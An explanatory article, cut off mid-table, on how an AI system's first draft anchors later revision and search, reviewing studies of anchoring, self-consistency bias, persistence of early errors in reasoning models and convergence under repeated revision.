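# How first drafts anchor iterative refinement and search in AI systems

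## What it means for a search to be anchored to its first draft

In iterative refinement, an AI system produces a first answer and then tries to improve it. The system drafts a program, proof, essay or plan, and a search procedure revises the draft, branches from it or compares it with other attempts until the budget runs out or a check accepts the result. Coding assistants work this way when they write code, run tests and edit the code, as do research systems that spend hundreds of rounds looking for a faster algorithm. Most later versions are built from earlier ones, so the first draft can affect the final result. A search is anchored when its final result depends on the first draft more than the draft's merit justifies.

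The generator in these systems is usually a language model, a neural network that produces text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each step, the model computes a probability for every possible next token based on all the text so far, called its context, and the system randomly draws one according to those probabilities. The same context can therefore lead to different answers. The context includes the instructions, whatever the model has already written, and anything the surrounding software has added, such as an earlier draft or a list of failed tests. A draft in the context shifts the probabilities of everything that comes after it.

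### Four ways to search

Suppose a weather station sends in the times of its readings, in minutes, and someone wants to know the longest gap between two readings. A model's draft might be this Python program:

```
def longest_gap(t):
    return max(b - a for a, b in zip(t, t[1:]))
```

The program subtracts each time from the one after it in the list and returns the largest difference. That works only if the list is in time order. If the station stores readings when its connection drops and sends them late, readings taken at minutes 0, 5 and 10 may arrive as 0, 10, 5. The program then returns 10 instead of the correct answer, 5.

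In a revision loop, a model repeatedly rewrites the latest version of its output, with or without feedback. Wu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Converge to Themselves?*, write this as V(t+1) = R(V(t)), where R is the same model with the same instructions at every step. When revising the gap program, the model might add a check for empty lists on the first pass, a comment on the second and clearer names on the third. It may also notice the program's assumption about time order, but nothing in the context draws attention to that assumption unless someone supplies a list that breaks it.

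Best-of-n draws n separate attempts from a model and keeps the one that a scorer ranks highest. Each attempt is a restart, meaning that it is made with no earlier attempt in the context. Perhaps three of eight attempts sort the list first. Whether one of those three is chosen depends on the verifier, which is the test, model or person that accepts, rejects or scores candidates. If every test list is already in time order, all eight attempts pass, and a tie-break on speed would favour the programs that skip the sorting.

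A tree search keeps several partial or complete solutions and repeatedly chooses which one to extend. Starting from the draft, it might grow one branch that handles empty lists, another that writes the calculation as an explicit loop, and a third that sorts. If the third performs poorly, the search can go back to the first. *FML-bench* (Zou, Lam and colleagues, 2026) compares six research agents, including AIDE, which alternates between improving the best solution in its tree and debugging the ones that failed.

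Program evolution keeps a population of programs. A language model mutates or combines them, and programs survive based on their scores. In the formal description given by *EvoX* (2026), a search strategy picks a parent from a database, the model writes a new candidate, and an evaluator returns a score along with logs or other feedback. Runs can be small. *Evolving Inspectable O-RAN Slicing xApps with LLMs* (2026), which evolves control programs for mobile networks, allows 64 proposals per run: 16 initial programs, then 12 rounds of four mutations. A surviving program's lineage is the chain of parents that leads back to the draft it came from.

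### Anchoring and fixation in people

The word "anchoring" comes from psychology. In 1974 Tversky and Kahneman, in *Judgment under Uncertainty*, described an experiment in which people watched a wheel of fortune stop at a number and then estimated the percentage of African countries in the United Nations. When the wheel stopped at 10 the median estimate was 25, and when it stopped at 65 the median was 45. Paying people for accuracy did not reduce the effect. In another experiment, high school students had five seconds to estimate a product. Those who saw 1 × 2 × 3 and so on up to 8 gave a median estimate of 512, and those who saw the same numbers in descending order gave 2,250. The correct answer is 40,320. The anchor in this experiment was the students' own partial calculation, which is closer to a model revising its own draft. The term "design fixation" dates from a 1991 study by Jansson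 and Smith, who defined it as "blind adherence to a set of ideas or concepts" that limits a design. Crilly and Coimbra Cardoso (2017), in *Where next for research on fixation, inspiration and creativity in design?*, describe how student designers worked on a car-mounted bicycle rack, a measuring cup for the blind and a spill-proof coffee cup. Those who saw a picture of an existing solution tended to repeat its features, including deliberate flaws that contradicted the brief, even when told to avoid them.

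Jansson and Smith also had a control group that saw no picture. This group matters because some features would turn up in anyone's sketches. *Exposure effects in design idea generation* examines whether the repetition comes from unconscious conformity or sampling probability. The same question arises with language models.

Language models also show the numerical anchoring that psychologists study. In *Understanding the Anchoring Effect of LLM with Synthetic Data*, Huang, Bie and colleagues (2025) put high or low numbers before factual questions and found a clear effect on 22% to 61% of the questions, depending on the model. The models they tested are now old, but the index they borrowed from psychology is still useful. It is the difference between the two median answers divided by the difference between the two anchors, which for the wheel of fortune is 20/55, or about 0.36. Unlike an arbitrary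 number, though, a draft is a serious attempt at the task, so it deserves some weight.

### What a search can keep

A search can retain the draft's wording, its errors or its approach, meaning the underlying method or interpretation, and it can easily change one while keeping another. In the gap program, the wording is the names and layout, and the approach is to compare neighbours in order of arrival. A revision can rename every variable and split the function in three without changing the approach. Adding one line to sort the list replaces the approach and leaves the rest unchanged. An error can also outlast the approach it came with. If the draft had read clock times without their dates, a version that sorts would still misjudge a gap that runs past midnight.

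A search should leave a draft unchanged if it is already right, and even a mediocre draft contains work that would be wasteful to repeat. In the mobile-network experiments, repeated prompting alone gained little after the first draws, while every variant that built on earlier programs kept improving. Crilly and Coimbra Cardoso make a similar case for human designers. They note that a conventional feature may reflect years of refinement whose reasons the redesigner does not know, and that any change in aerospace or pharmaceuticals can require new tests and certification. *Let the Barbarians In* (2025), on the use of AI to improve computer systems, gives an example from program evolution in which the task was to reorder database tables so that a language model could reuse more of its earlier computation. The search stagnated when it started from an overly simple program. The best published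 method already achieved high reuse, so a search that started there could focus on running time, and it found a solution three times as fast within 100 iterations.

### The changed-draft test

If every run on a task ends in much the same program, the draft may have anchored the search, or the model may tend towards the same familiar forms whatever draft it starts from. *Understanding Design Fixation in Generative AI* (Chen, Song and colleagues, 2025) uses "design fixation" for the sameness of AI-generated designs and attributes it mainly to training data, which makes it a model preference in this sense. An experiment can distinguish the two explanations by starting runs from drafts with different approaches while keeping the model, instructions, verifier and budget fixed. If the final programs differ according to the starting draft, the search is anchored, whereas if they all converge on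 one form, the cause is the model's preference.

Perez, Kovač and colleagues (2024), in *When LLMs Play the Telephone Game*, give the test a numerical form. They took 20 human-written texts and passed each through chains of 50 model calls, with every call rewriting the output of the last. For a property such as length or toxicity, they then fitted a line:

final value = I + s × initial value

A slope s near 1 means that differences between the starting texts persist to the end, and a slope near 0 means that the chains end in about the same place. For slopes in between, the line predicts that the chains would settle at I/(1 − s) if they continued. If I is 100 words and s is 0.5, they would settle at 200 words. A 600-word text would be 400 words long after one chain, 300 after a second, and closer to 200 after each further chain. The degree of anchoring therefore depends on how long the search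 runs, and a result can be anchored after a short search but not after a longer one.

The slope also varied by property and instruction. Toxicity converged more strongly than length, and asking the model to continue a text produced more convergence than asking it to rephrase the text. Within one revision loop, some properties can therefore stay anchored to the first draft while others follow the model's preference.

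A result about Bayesian learners, who combine prior beliefs with evidence, gives a theoretical reason to expect the influence of a chain's starting point to fade. If each learner sees only data generated from the previous learner's guess, and draws its own guess at random from its updated beliefs, the guesses eventually follow the learners' shared prior, whatever data the chain began with. Zhu and Griffiths (2024) build on this result in *Eliciting the Priors of Large Language Models using Iterated In-Context Learning*. They showed GPT-4 the results of ten coin flips, asked for the coin's chance of heads, generated ten new flips from the answer and repeated this for 12 rounds. Chains that began at 0.3, 0.5 and 0.7 moved towards a distribution with most of its mass near 0 or 1.

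The coin example shows how the changed-draft test can mislead. One chain may end near 0 and another near 1 even though neither result depends much on where it started. "Meeting at one form" therefore has to mean that every draft leads to the same spread of results, and checking this takes several runs per draft. Single runs also mislead in program evolution. *Evolution or Illusion?* (Oved, Pony and colleagues, 2026) found a task on which the search strategy that looked worst with one seed was the best with forty.

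The theorem is only a limited guide to revision loops. It assumes that the learner samples its answers, which *Do Language Models Have Bayesian Brains?* (2025) distinguishes from deterministic answering. A revision loop also puts the entire previous version in the context, whereas the theorem's learners see only data generated from the previous guess, so the draft has many more ways to persist.

Anchoring is hard to separate from the quality of the first draft, because drafts that differ in approach usually differ in quality too. *HarnessTTT* (2026) ran the same search on a mathematical optimisation problem from two programs that scored 0.896 and 0.909. After 15 rounds, the searches had reached 0.922 and 0.930, so more than half of the original gap remained. *EPOCH* (2026) reports a larger effect for CALM, a method that evolves rules for finding short routes through a set of cities. With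 one of the two models tested, CALM's final gap to the reference solution was 9.31% when it started from a standard rule and 14.51% when it started from a rule that scored all unvisited cities alike. Both results show that the outcome depends on the starting draft, but they don't show how much of that dependence is anchoring, because a better draft also leaves less to improve within a fixed budget.

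A case in which the weaker draft leads to the better result is stronger evidence of anchoring, because a head start cannot explain it. On another task in *Let the Barbarians In*, called Can't-Be-Late, evolution from a simple greedy program gave better results than evolution from a stronger published policy, which restricted exploration. Where there is no such case, the best experiment is probably to compare drafts that have equal scores but take different approaches.

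Searches from different first drafts should converge even without anchoring if the task has one right answer and the verifier recognises it. *Mutation Without Variation* (Gurkan, Stonedahl and Wilensky, 2026) removed scoring to rule out this explanation, and the mutated programs still kept returning to a few forms. The rules of a search can also anchor it to its first draft, even if the model does not. In *RankEvolve* (2026), which evolves ranking formulas for search engines, one starting program left so little open to change that evolution resembled an automated search over settings.

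### Measuring distance and diversity

Normalized edit distance is the fewest single-character insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn one version into another, divided by the length of the longer version. It runs from 0 for identical texts to 1. Sorting the list in the gap program takes one new line, `t = sorted(t)`, which adds 18 characters including indentation and the line break. The new version has 85 characters, so the distance is 18/85, or 0.21. In a program of 2,000 characters, the same repair would give a distance below 0.01. Wu and colleagues count a text as approximately converged when two successive revisions each change it by less than 0.02 and its word count by less than 3%. A short edit could change the approach and still fall below the 0.02 threshold, and new names and comments can push the distance above 0.5 without changing the approach.

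Which versions one compares also matters. Small distances between consecutive versions show that a text has settled, but not that other first drafts would have led to the same final text. Wu and colleagues started each abstract from a single version, so their results do not test this. Javaji, Gauri and Zhu (2025), in *Another Turn, Better Output?*, track movement in meaning across twelve turns separately from the change between consecutive turns, and also record growth in length.

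Code embeddings are less sensitive to wording. An embedding is a list of numbers that a neural network assigns to a piece of code, so that similar pieces lie close together. Zou and colleagues use a network that accounts for how data flows through a program. Their measure "Reach" is the largest distance between the starting code and any valid version the search produced. A search can therefore score high even if its final version is close to the draft. The distance between the draft and the final version is more relevant to anchoring.

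Zou and colleagues count distinct approaches by grouping the embeddings into clusters, then divide the number of clusters by the number of valid steps. OpenEvolve, an open-source system for program evolution, scored highest of the six agents on this measure but had the lowest Reach, so it produced many kinds of solution, all fairly near the starting code. Each cluster is a group of similar code, and whether two clusters are two different approaches is a matter of judgement. Gurkan and colleagues instead count "skeletons", which are programs with the particular actions, directions and conditions blanked out, leaving only the control structure. Two programs with the same skeleton can still behave differently. Neither count detects an error shared by all or most of the candidates, such as ten differently built gap programs that all assume time order.

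Design research offers a more direct way to measure how much of a starting example survives. In *The Effects of Generative AI on Design Fixation and Divergent Thinking*, Wadinambiarachchi, Kelly and colleagues (2024) listed 14 features of an example drawing and calculated what share reappeared in each participant's sketch. One could likewise measure what share of a draft's features reappear in later versions, but would have to decide in advance which features matter.

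Length of lineage is the number of parent-to-child steps between the draft and the final solution. Each step is a chance for the search to leave its draft, but the count doesn't measure how much the program changed, since twenty steps may only adjust constants and a single step may rewrite the program. A program that combines two parents has more than one line of descent, and in best-of-n the length is always zero. Running the gap program on 0, 10, 5 is a quicker way to find out whether the search moved away from the draft.

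## Why a model tends to keep an answer it has already given

In the smallest possible search, a model answers a question, sees its answer again, and has one chance to change it. Researchers can control what the model sees much more tightly in this setup than in a long search, so it provides the clearest causal evidence for anchoring. The same experiments also show that models give up their answers too easily when someone disagrees.

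### How an answer becomes evidence for itself

A language model's probability for a whole response is a product with one factor per token:

P(y₁, …, yₙ | q) = P(y₁ | q) × P(y₂ | q, y₁) × … × P(yₙ | q, y₁, …, yₙ₋₁)

Here q is the question and each y is a token of the response. Ordinary generation never removes a token. If a response goes wrong, the model can write "wait, that is wrong", but the wrong text stays in the context along with the correction.

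Suppose someone asks a model for the longest gap between readings whose timestamps arrived in the order 0, 10, 5, and the response begins "The longest gap is 10." The correct answer is 5, because the readings are out of order. In the text that models learn from, however, an answer is usually followed by reasons that support it, so the model is more likely to continue with "because 10 − 0 = 10" than with "but the readings are out of order." If the user then asks for a check, the context already contains two statements in favour of 10, and the check may add a third. All three come from the same initial guess, but nothing in the context indicates this. A misreading of the request can persist in the same way.

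A model can reasonably be somewhat more confident in an answer it has already given if that answer sums up work the model can no longer see. But if the model answered straight from memory, it sampled the answer from probabilities it would compute again if asked again. Seeing the answer provides no new information and would not change an ideal reasoner's confidence, so any increase in the model's confidence is anchoring.

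Models can change their answers by chance, so measuring how much a first answer influences the second requires comparing second answers given with the first in view to second answers given without it. For example, if a model gives one option a probability of 0.7 and the other 0.3, two independent draws agree with probability 0.7² + 0.3² = 0.58, so the answer changes 42% of the time even when the first has no influence on the second.

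### Showing and hiding the first answer

Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues made this comparison in *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism* (2025). The figures below are from the preprint; *Nature Machine Intelligence* published a later version in 2026. They mainly tested Gemma 3 12B, an open-weight model from Google, asking it 2,000 questions about the latitude of cities, each with two options, such as 16.8 and 25.3. A second prompt then gave the model invented advice, attributed to another language model with a stated accuracy of 50% to 100%, and asked for a final answer. The advice agreed with the first answer, disagreed with it or was blank. In half of the conditions the model's first answer stayed in the conversation, and in the other half "xx" replaced it. The experimenters measured the model's confidence from the probabilities it gave to the two options,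 after rescaling them to match its real accuracy.

Across all kinds of advice, the model changed its answer in 32.5% of trials when its first answer was hidden and in 13.1% when it was visible. When the advice was blank and the first answer was visible, the model never changed it. Seeing its first answer also raised the model's confidence in that answer by 0.21 on a scale from 0 to 1, although it had learned nothing new.

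Disagreement had a strong effect in the other direction. When the adviser disagreed, the model changed its answer in 85.0% of trials with the first answer hidden and in 39.2% with it visible. Part of this is what a careful reasoner would do. Take a model with a confidence of 0.8 in option b, and an adviser with 70% accuracy who recommends a. By Bayes' rule, the confidence in b should become

(0.8 × 0.3) / (0.8 × 0.3 + 0.2 × 0.7) = 0.63

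and the model should keep b. But with the first answer hidden, contradictory advice moved Gemma's confidence 2.58 times as far, on average, as the rule prescribes. A drop of that size in the example would leave b at 0.37, and the model would switch. Advice that agreed moved confidence only about 1.1 times as far as it should. On a two-option question an adviser with 50% accuracy is no better than a coin, yet the model followed such an adviser more than half the time whenever its own initial confidence was below about 0.77.

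Kumaran and colleagues also compared the model's final confidence in its first answer with the ideal value. Positive numbers mean that the model was too confident:

| Advice | First answer hidden | First answer visible |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Blank | 0.001 | 0.210 |
| Agrees | 0.051 | 0.090 |
| Disagrees | −0.300 | 0.086 |

When the model can see its earlier answer and an adviser disagrees with it, the two biases partly cancel, so the model's confidence is closer to the ideal than it would be with either bias alone. A revision loop without feedback resembles the first row of the table, and one with a critic resembles the last. The same model might therefore keep a wrong draft when nobody comments on it and drop a correct one after a mistaken objection.

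The experimenters then tested two simpler explanations. To check whether the model was just copying the visible answer, they asked it which of two numbers was even and planted a wrong first answer. The model changed the planted answer in 74.5% of trials and its own answers in 8.8%, so it was rereading the question, but it still left a plainly wrong answer in place about a quarter of the time. To check whether text in the prompt outweighs knowledge from training, they invented cities and listed all the latitudes in the prompt. The effect was about as large as before.

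The effect disappeared when the prompt credited the visible answer to another model of similar size. The model then changed the answer in 33.2% of trials when it was visible and 31.3% when it was hidden. Kumaran and colleagues conclude that the cause is a drive for self-consistency, not anchoring to whatever answer came before. The results also fit a simpler explanation that requires no such drive. The model could have learned the pattern from written conversations, where speakers usually stand by their own statements and treat other people's more freely. Under either explanation, the effect of a visible answer depends on its source. Huang and colleagues found that unattributed numbers can still shift estimates, so some kinds of anchoring don't depend on authorship.

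This suggests that a model in a search system may be less likely to keep a program pasted into the prompt as a file than the same program shown as its own earlier turn. That is a guess based on multiple-choice answers, and a program gives the model much more to build on. Zhuang (2025), in *LLM Agents Can Be Choice-Supportive Biased Evaluators*, also found that the bias varied greatly with the prompt's wording and how much context was preserved, and that it grew when the agents perceived themselves to be in control.

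A model's stated confidence is probably a poor guide to whether it should keep its answer. In *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, Kumaran (2026) tested models that could decline to answer and found that their stated confidence was more closely related to their commitment to an answer than to whether it was correct.

### First answers inside a chain of reasoning

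Reasoning models write out a long chain of working before their final answer. They often reach an answer partway through and then check it or try another method, so a single response can contain a small search.

Kang, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *First Try Matters*, collected 3,427 responses from each of eight reasoning models on five sets of mathematics problems. They used another model to mark every point where a response reached an answer. Over 90% of the stretches of text between one answer and the next left the answer unchanged, and usually less than 2% changed a wrong answer to a right one. The text after the first answer made up between 16.8% and 47.8% of all tokens and raised accuracy by 1.4 to 3.5 percentage points. Much of this persistence is appropriate, since many of the first answers were right.

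A model's first answer is already linked to the reasoning that came before it. In *Lost at the Beginning of Reasoning*, Liao, Chen and colleagues (2025) studied the first step of that reasoning, which they defined as everything before the word "Alternatively". They stopped the model at that point, made it answer immediately, and compared the result with the answer it gave after reasoning in full. They used questions from AIME, an American mathematics contest, collected 64 responses to each, and excluded questions that the model always or never solved. For DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, a small open reasoning model, final accuracy was 40% lower when the first step led to a wrong answer, and the correlation between the two results was 0.60.

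*FoE* (short for "Forest of Errors"; Jiang, Dong and colleagues, 2026) compared the first complete solution in a response with later ones, across five models and two benchmarks. It reports that later solutions fail to correct a wrong first one 75.4% to 82.8% of the time, but the totals behind those percentages include cases in which the first solution was right and the later one wrong. With those cases excluded, later solutions stayed wrong about 92% to 99% of the time.

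In the same table, 13.0% to 21.2% of cases went from a right first answer to a wrong later one, and only 0.9% to 7.1% went from wrong to right. If all the solutions in a response were equally good, independent attempts, the two kinds of change would be about equally common, so the later solutions must have been worse on average. Kang and colleagues, by contrast, found a small net gain. A difference in method may partly explain this, since they compared the first answer with the response's final answer, whereas Jiang and colleagues compared it with the later solutions.

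A model can also favor its later answer over an earlier one, which may explain how a wrong later solution gets chosen. In *Not All Test-Time Compute Is Evidence*, Shen and Yao (2026) took cases in which Qwen3-8B had been confident of one answer midway through its reasoning but finished with another. They showed the model both answers without saying which was which, and it chose the later one over 95% of the time. When only the earlier answer was right, the model chose it in none of the cases on one benchmark and 6.7% of them on another.

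### Whether difficulty explains the persistence

A model is likely to fail a hard question on its first attempt and on every later one, so the results will tend to agree even if no attempt influences another.

A model's failures can be correlated across attempts without any anchoring, because some questions are harder than others. Suppose half the questions on a test are easy, with a 90% chance of success on each attempt, and half are hard, with a 10% chance. A model answers every question twice, with no memory of the first attempt. Half of the first attempts fail. Both attempts fail on 1% of the easy questions and 81% of the hard ones, which is 41% of the whole test. The second attempt therefore fails 82% of the time after a failed first attempt and 18% of the time after a successful one. The correlation between the attempts is 0.64, slightly higher than the one Liao and colleagues found.

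The counts by Kang and colleagues and by Jiang and colleagues cannot rule out question difficulty as the explanation. Liao and colleagues partly address this by grouping questions according to how often the model solved them. In the hardest group, which the model solved at most a third of the time, accuracy was 43% lower after a wrong first step than after a right one. If the first step had no influence on the final answer to a given question, both accuracies would be averages of success rates between 0 and 33%, so they could differ by at most 33 points. Difficulty alone therefore cannot explain the gap if the 43% is in percentage points, as the accuracy drops elsewhere in the paper are. The groups are small, however, because they were drawn from only 38 questions.

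Even this evidence shows only that the first step matters, and a model should give some weight to a correct first step. Anchoring would mean that a wrong first step does harm that the model could have avoided.

A second rival explanation is model preference, a tendency to give the same answer even when no earlier answer is in the context. Shen and Yao asked two Qwen models for direct answers, then asked the same questions again with full reasoning. The models repeated 26% to 62% of their wrong direct answers, depending on the model and benchmark. Shen and Yao did not compare results with and without the first answer in the context, so a stable preference could explain the repetition just as well as anchoring. Separate samples from one model also tend to share wrong answers, even though none has an earlier answer in its context.

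### Starting a model from a wrong attempt

To apply the changed-draft test to a single response, researchers keep the question the same and vary the text that the model continues from. In *Training Reasoning Models on Saturated Problems via Failure-Prefix Conditioning*, Kim, Shrestha and colleagues (2026) did this with a reasoning model of 1.5 billion parameters and 2,147 easy mathematics questions, each of which the model had solved in 121 to 127 of 128 attempts. They took one wrong attempt at each question, cut it off after 10%, 20% and so on up to 90% of its length, and had the model continue from each cut.

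Success tended to fall towards zero as the experimenters kept more of the wrong attempt. For training, they cut each attempt at the point where the model succeeded closest to half the time. They selected for that rate, so it is not an average effect, but it shows that a faulty beginning can make the model fail about half the time on a question it normally solves at least 94% of the time. The question was still in the context, so the model could have ignored the beginning and solved the problem as usual. Neither the question's difficulty nor a general preference for the wrong answer can explain the drop, since the model almost never gives that answer when it starts afresh.

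Even the early part of a wrong response can lower a model's accuracy. *Re²* (2026) reports a similar experiment in which wrong responses were cut at 20%, 40%, 60% and 80% of their length. For most of them, continuing from the first fifth gave markedly lower accuracy than starting afresh. *Inject a Turn, Not a Token* (2026) examines individual failures in more detail, using 16 continuations from each of ten evenly spaced points. In its examples from Qwen3-4B on the 2026 AIME problems, the success rate was high from the early points, then fell sharply and stayed low. These attempts began soundly, and one or a few passages did most of the harm. *Dissecting Failure Dynamics in Large Language Model Reasoning* (2026) reports that errors in a 1.5-billion-parameter model often appear early and spread through steps that are each consistent with the one before, although the model can sometimes still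 recover from the same point.

Liao and colleagues tested a much smaller change. They took a correct conclusion the model had written, removed the sentences that announced the answer, and put the rest at the start of a new chain of reasoning, either intact or with 1 or 10 added to or subtracted from the answer wherever it still appeared. The DeepSeek model solved 94.8% of the problems from the intact text and 28.5% from the altered text, and Qwen3-8B went from 71.4% to 37.0%. The intact text nearly gives away the answer, so these gaps overstate the harm of a bad start.

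Their benchmark, LaBoR, compares a faulty first step with no first step, which is a fairer comparison. It has 53 hard questions, each with a faulty opening written by the 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model. Neither that model nor one twice its size recovered from these openings. Eight open models tried the questions with and without them. The largest, Qwen3-235B-A22B, did equally well both ways, and the others scored 3.7 to 11.4 percentage points lower with them, a difference of two to six questions. The best score was only 47.2%, so scores had less room to fall than on the easy questions that Kim and colleagues used.

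Warning a model about an early error seems to lose most of its effect once the model has built a complete solution on that error. Jiang and colleagues inserted remarks into Qwen3-8B's reasoning that pointed to an error made early on. While the model was still on its first solution, it truly corrected the error in 67.1% of cases. In later solutions, 64.2% of its responses were what they call fake corrections, which changed the wording but kept the old logic, and another 31.1% made no correction at all. Repairs to the reasoning slowed the growth of new errors when they fixed an error that had led to others, but not when they fixed only the later ones.

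### When the evidence is still in view

A model can settle on a wrong answer while the evidence against it is still in its context. Pan, Xu and Shen (2026), in *The Image Still Has a Say*, studied wrong answers that the image-and-text model Qwen2.5-VL-7B gave to multiple-choice questions about pictures. They measured the probability of every option before the reasoning began and after each quarter of it. In 33.8% of the errors, the wrong option had become the most probable by the midpoint and stayed so until the end. On average, the right option was slightly more probable than the wrong one at the start (0.285 to 0.268) but less probable after the first quarter.

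That reversal proves little by itself, because Pan and colleagues looked only at errors, where the wrong option had to overtake the right one at some point. In a more informative test, they replaced the image with a blank, blurred or unrelated one and measured how much each option's probability changed. At the end of the reasoning, the real image supported the right option more than it had at the start, and more than it supported the wrong one, but the written reasoning outweighed it.

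Pan and colleagues then left the reasoning unchanged and intervened only while the model produced its final answer. Attention weights determine how much each part of the context contributes to the next token. The researchers shifted some attention from the text tied to the chosen answer to the relevant parts of the image. Accuracy rose in all 30 combinations of model and benchmark, by 2.6 points on average. For Qwen2.5-VL-7B, the change corrected 7.2% to 17.8% of wrong answers, depending on the benchmark, and made 1.4% to 3.4% of right answers wrong. Some errors therefore came from giving this text too much weight at the last step. Most of the wrong answers remained wrong, and these may have had other causes.

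### Guesses that the model never writes down

A model can also have a first answer that does not appear in its response. In *The First Impression Problem*, Dang, Li and colleagues (2025) made reasoning models answer each question 64 times without reasoning, to estimate what they would guess from the question alone. By majority vote, DeepSeek-R1's guesses were right on 3.3% of the 2024 AIME problems, compared with 76.7% after reasoning. A bad first guess usually does not decide the answer if the model reasons before it writes one.

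The guess seems to affect the length of the response instead. Responses were roughly 20% to 40% longer when the guess was further from the answer the reasoning reached. To test for a causal link, Dang and colleagues deleted the question from the context as soon as the reasoning reached an answer. The remaining reasoning shrank by 31% to 53%, and accuracy barely changed. They believe that rereading the question brings back the guess, which conflicts with the written answer and leads to more checking. But removing the question also leaves the model with less to check against, which could itself shorten the reasoning. Their other experiment is stronger evidence for a causal link. Overthinking got worse when the model was trained to make wrong guesses and decreased when it was trained to make right ones.

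When a model's preference conflicts with the answer it has already written, the model does extra checking but usually returns to the same answer. Lengthy checking is therefore weak evidence that a model has reconsidered its approach.

### Larger and newer models

Most of the experiments that plant or cut off reasoning used open models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters. Some results suggest that the problem shrinks with scale. Zhuang reports that the bias towards one's own choices may be weaker in larger models, and in LaBoR a bad opening affected every model except the largest. Reasoning also gives some protection against anchors from outside. In tests by Huang and colleagues, irrelevant numbers anchored the two reasoning models on 5% and 15% of questions, compared with 20% for GPT-4o-mini and 35% for a small Qwen model. GPT-4o did about as well, at 12.8%, without reasoning at length.

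More accurate models do not always recover better from a faulty opening, however. Two of the models in LaBoR were made by further training a third, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B. Both were significantly more accurate than the original on the questions alone, but a faulty opening lowered their scores by 9.4 and 9.5 points, compared with 3.7 for the original. Kumaran and colleagues found the preference for a visible answer in Gemma, GPT-4o and o1-preview, an early reasoning model from OpenAI.

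Training can reduce this weakness. Kim and colleagues trained their small model to continue from the wrong beginnings they had collected, and its average score on five mathematics benchmarks rose from 40.6% to 44.5%. Training on the same questions without those beginnings raised it only to 40.7%. The model trained on wrong beginnings recovered from them better but gained somewhat less from correct ones.

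The studies from 2026 mostly apply new methods to older models. In October, Shen and Yao tested Qwen3 models from 2025, and *Inject a Turn, Not a Token* tested a Qwen3 model with 4 billion parameters on a 2026 contest. One reason is that planting a faulty step requires writing inside the model's reasoning, which, as Liao and colleagues explain, the companies that sell access to closed models generally do not allow. When they instead put the faulty step in the user's message for o4-mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the results differed from those for the open models. A model may treat text in the user's message as part of the question. Kumaran and colleagues compared showing a model its first answer with hiding it, which needs no such access, so their experiment could be repeated on the strongest models of late 2026.

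## What repeated revision changes in a draft and what it leaves

In a revision loop, the model R turns each version of a text into the next, V(t+1) = R(V(t)), starting from the draft V(0). When R returns a version unchanged, the loop has reached a fixed point, and further rounds change nothing unless random sampling or new feedback alters the text. The text at a fixed point can be a good answer or a bad one, and it may differ from the draft only in having tidier sentences.

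### How quickly a text settles

Wu and colleagues had GPT-5.5 revise 50 abstracts from ICML 2025, a machine learning conference, ten times each. They ran the experiment once at temperature 0, where the model chooses the most probable token at every step, and once at the default temperature, where it samples. At temperature 0, the first revision changed an abstract by a normalized edit distance of 0.0592 on average, and the tenth by 0.0003. All 50 abstracts reached an exact fixed point, where a revision returned the text unchanged, after 2.6 revisions on average. Four of them changed again in the tenth revision, so the process was evidently not fully deterministic.

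At the default temperature, the average change per round closely followed a decaying curve:

Δ(t) = A·exp(−kt) + c, with A = 0.0585, k = 0.923 and c = 0.0070

Δ(t) is the distance between version t and the next one. A is the size of the initial burst of editing, k is the rate at which it fades, and c is the floor, a small amount of change that continues indefinitely. Since exp(−0.923) is about 0.40, the change above the floor in each round is about 40% of that in the round before. The curve gives 0.066 for the first revision, then 0.030, 0.016 and 0.011. In an abstract of 1,500 characters, the floor amounts to about ten characters per round.

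The ten fitted changes add up to only 0.17, so the average abstract ended at most about a sixth of its length away from the original. Wu and colleagues interpret the curve as relaxation towards a form that the model tends to produce, but it fits equally well with 50 abstracts that each stayed close to their own draft.

The instructions also made a quick stop likely. The prompt required GPT-5.5, which ran with reasoning switched off, to preserve every claim, method, result and number, to leave already optimal sentences alone, and to avoid needless paraphrase. A model that follows these instructions cannot change the approach and should soon run out of edits, so the experiment is weak evidence about a loop that is free to rethink its draft.

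The wording did improve, at least as rated by another model, Gemini 3.5 Flash. It compared three versions of each of ten abstracts and ranked the tenth revision first every time. The average score for scientific style rose from 3.5 out of 5 for the original to 4.1 after one revision and 5.0 after ten. The second increase is surprisingly large given how few edits followed the first round.

### Loops with more freedom

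Javaji and colleagues used much looser prompts, such as "improve it", and compared them with requests for a particular kind of change. For each revision, the model received only its previous output, not the original task. In programming, the better models did best on the first turn, and success often fell close to zero by the fourth. Claude Sonnet 4 solved 90% of the problems on the first turn in one condition, and its code grew more than fortyfold under vague prompts. Much of the drop in success may come from the missing task, because the previous output alone doesn't specify which behaviour the tests require.

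Coding agents that work on a complete task do far less damage. *Termination Lag* (2026) tracked runs after the agent first produced a correct patch. The agents spent 48% to 63% of their remaining steps on verification, such as running tests. Only 1% to 8% of these runs ended with an incorrect patch.

Javaji and colleagues found that repeated revision can change the substance of a mathematical answer without outside information. Over twelve turns, Claude's accuracy rose from 32.4% to 45.2%, and the accuracy of Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, rose from 6.9% to 40.5%. Most of the gain came from a prompt to elaborate on each step, which brought Claude to 76% and Llama to 82%. With a prompt that asked for an alternative method, accuracy often stayed below 20%. Perhaps writing out each step makes the model recompute it and find the error, while a request for another method leaves the old answer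 as the target. The result needs replication, because 82% is remarkably high for such a small model on problems rated above 7 out of 10 for difficulty, and another language model graded the answers.

Flaws can also build up when every new request adds to the same artefact. *MT-Web2Code* (2026) had coding agents edit web pages over several turns, starting each turn from either their own previous output or a correct version of it. They did about equally well at every turn when starting from correct versions, but the quality of their pages fell substantially when they built on their own output. Since the tasks were similarly difficult throughout, the inherited flaws must have caused the decline. This may not be anchoring, because a faulty page is harder to extend whoever wrote it.

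### Corrections that arrive after the first reading

Sometimes a draft takes the wrong approach because the model misunderstood the request. Lin, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Clarification Is Not Correction*, give the example of a user who wants to polish a memo for tomorrow's "review". The assistant writes for a board meeting, and the user then explains that the review is an engineering post-mortem. The assistant adds root causes, but the memo is still written to impress.

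To measure this effect, Lin and colleagues wrote tasks with an ambiguous request and a clarification, and presented the same information in three ways. They tested two models from 2025, and the larger one also judged the answers. The table gives the share of successful final answers:

| Order of information | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Everything at once | 54.2% | 62.3% |
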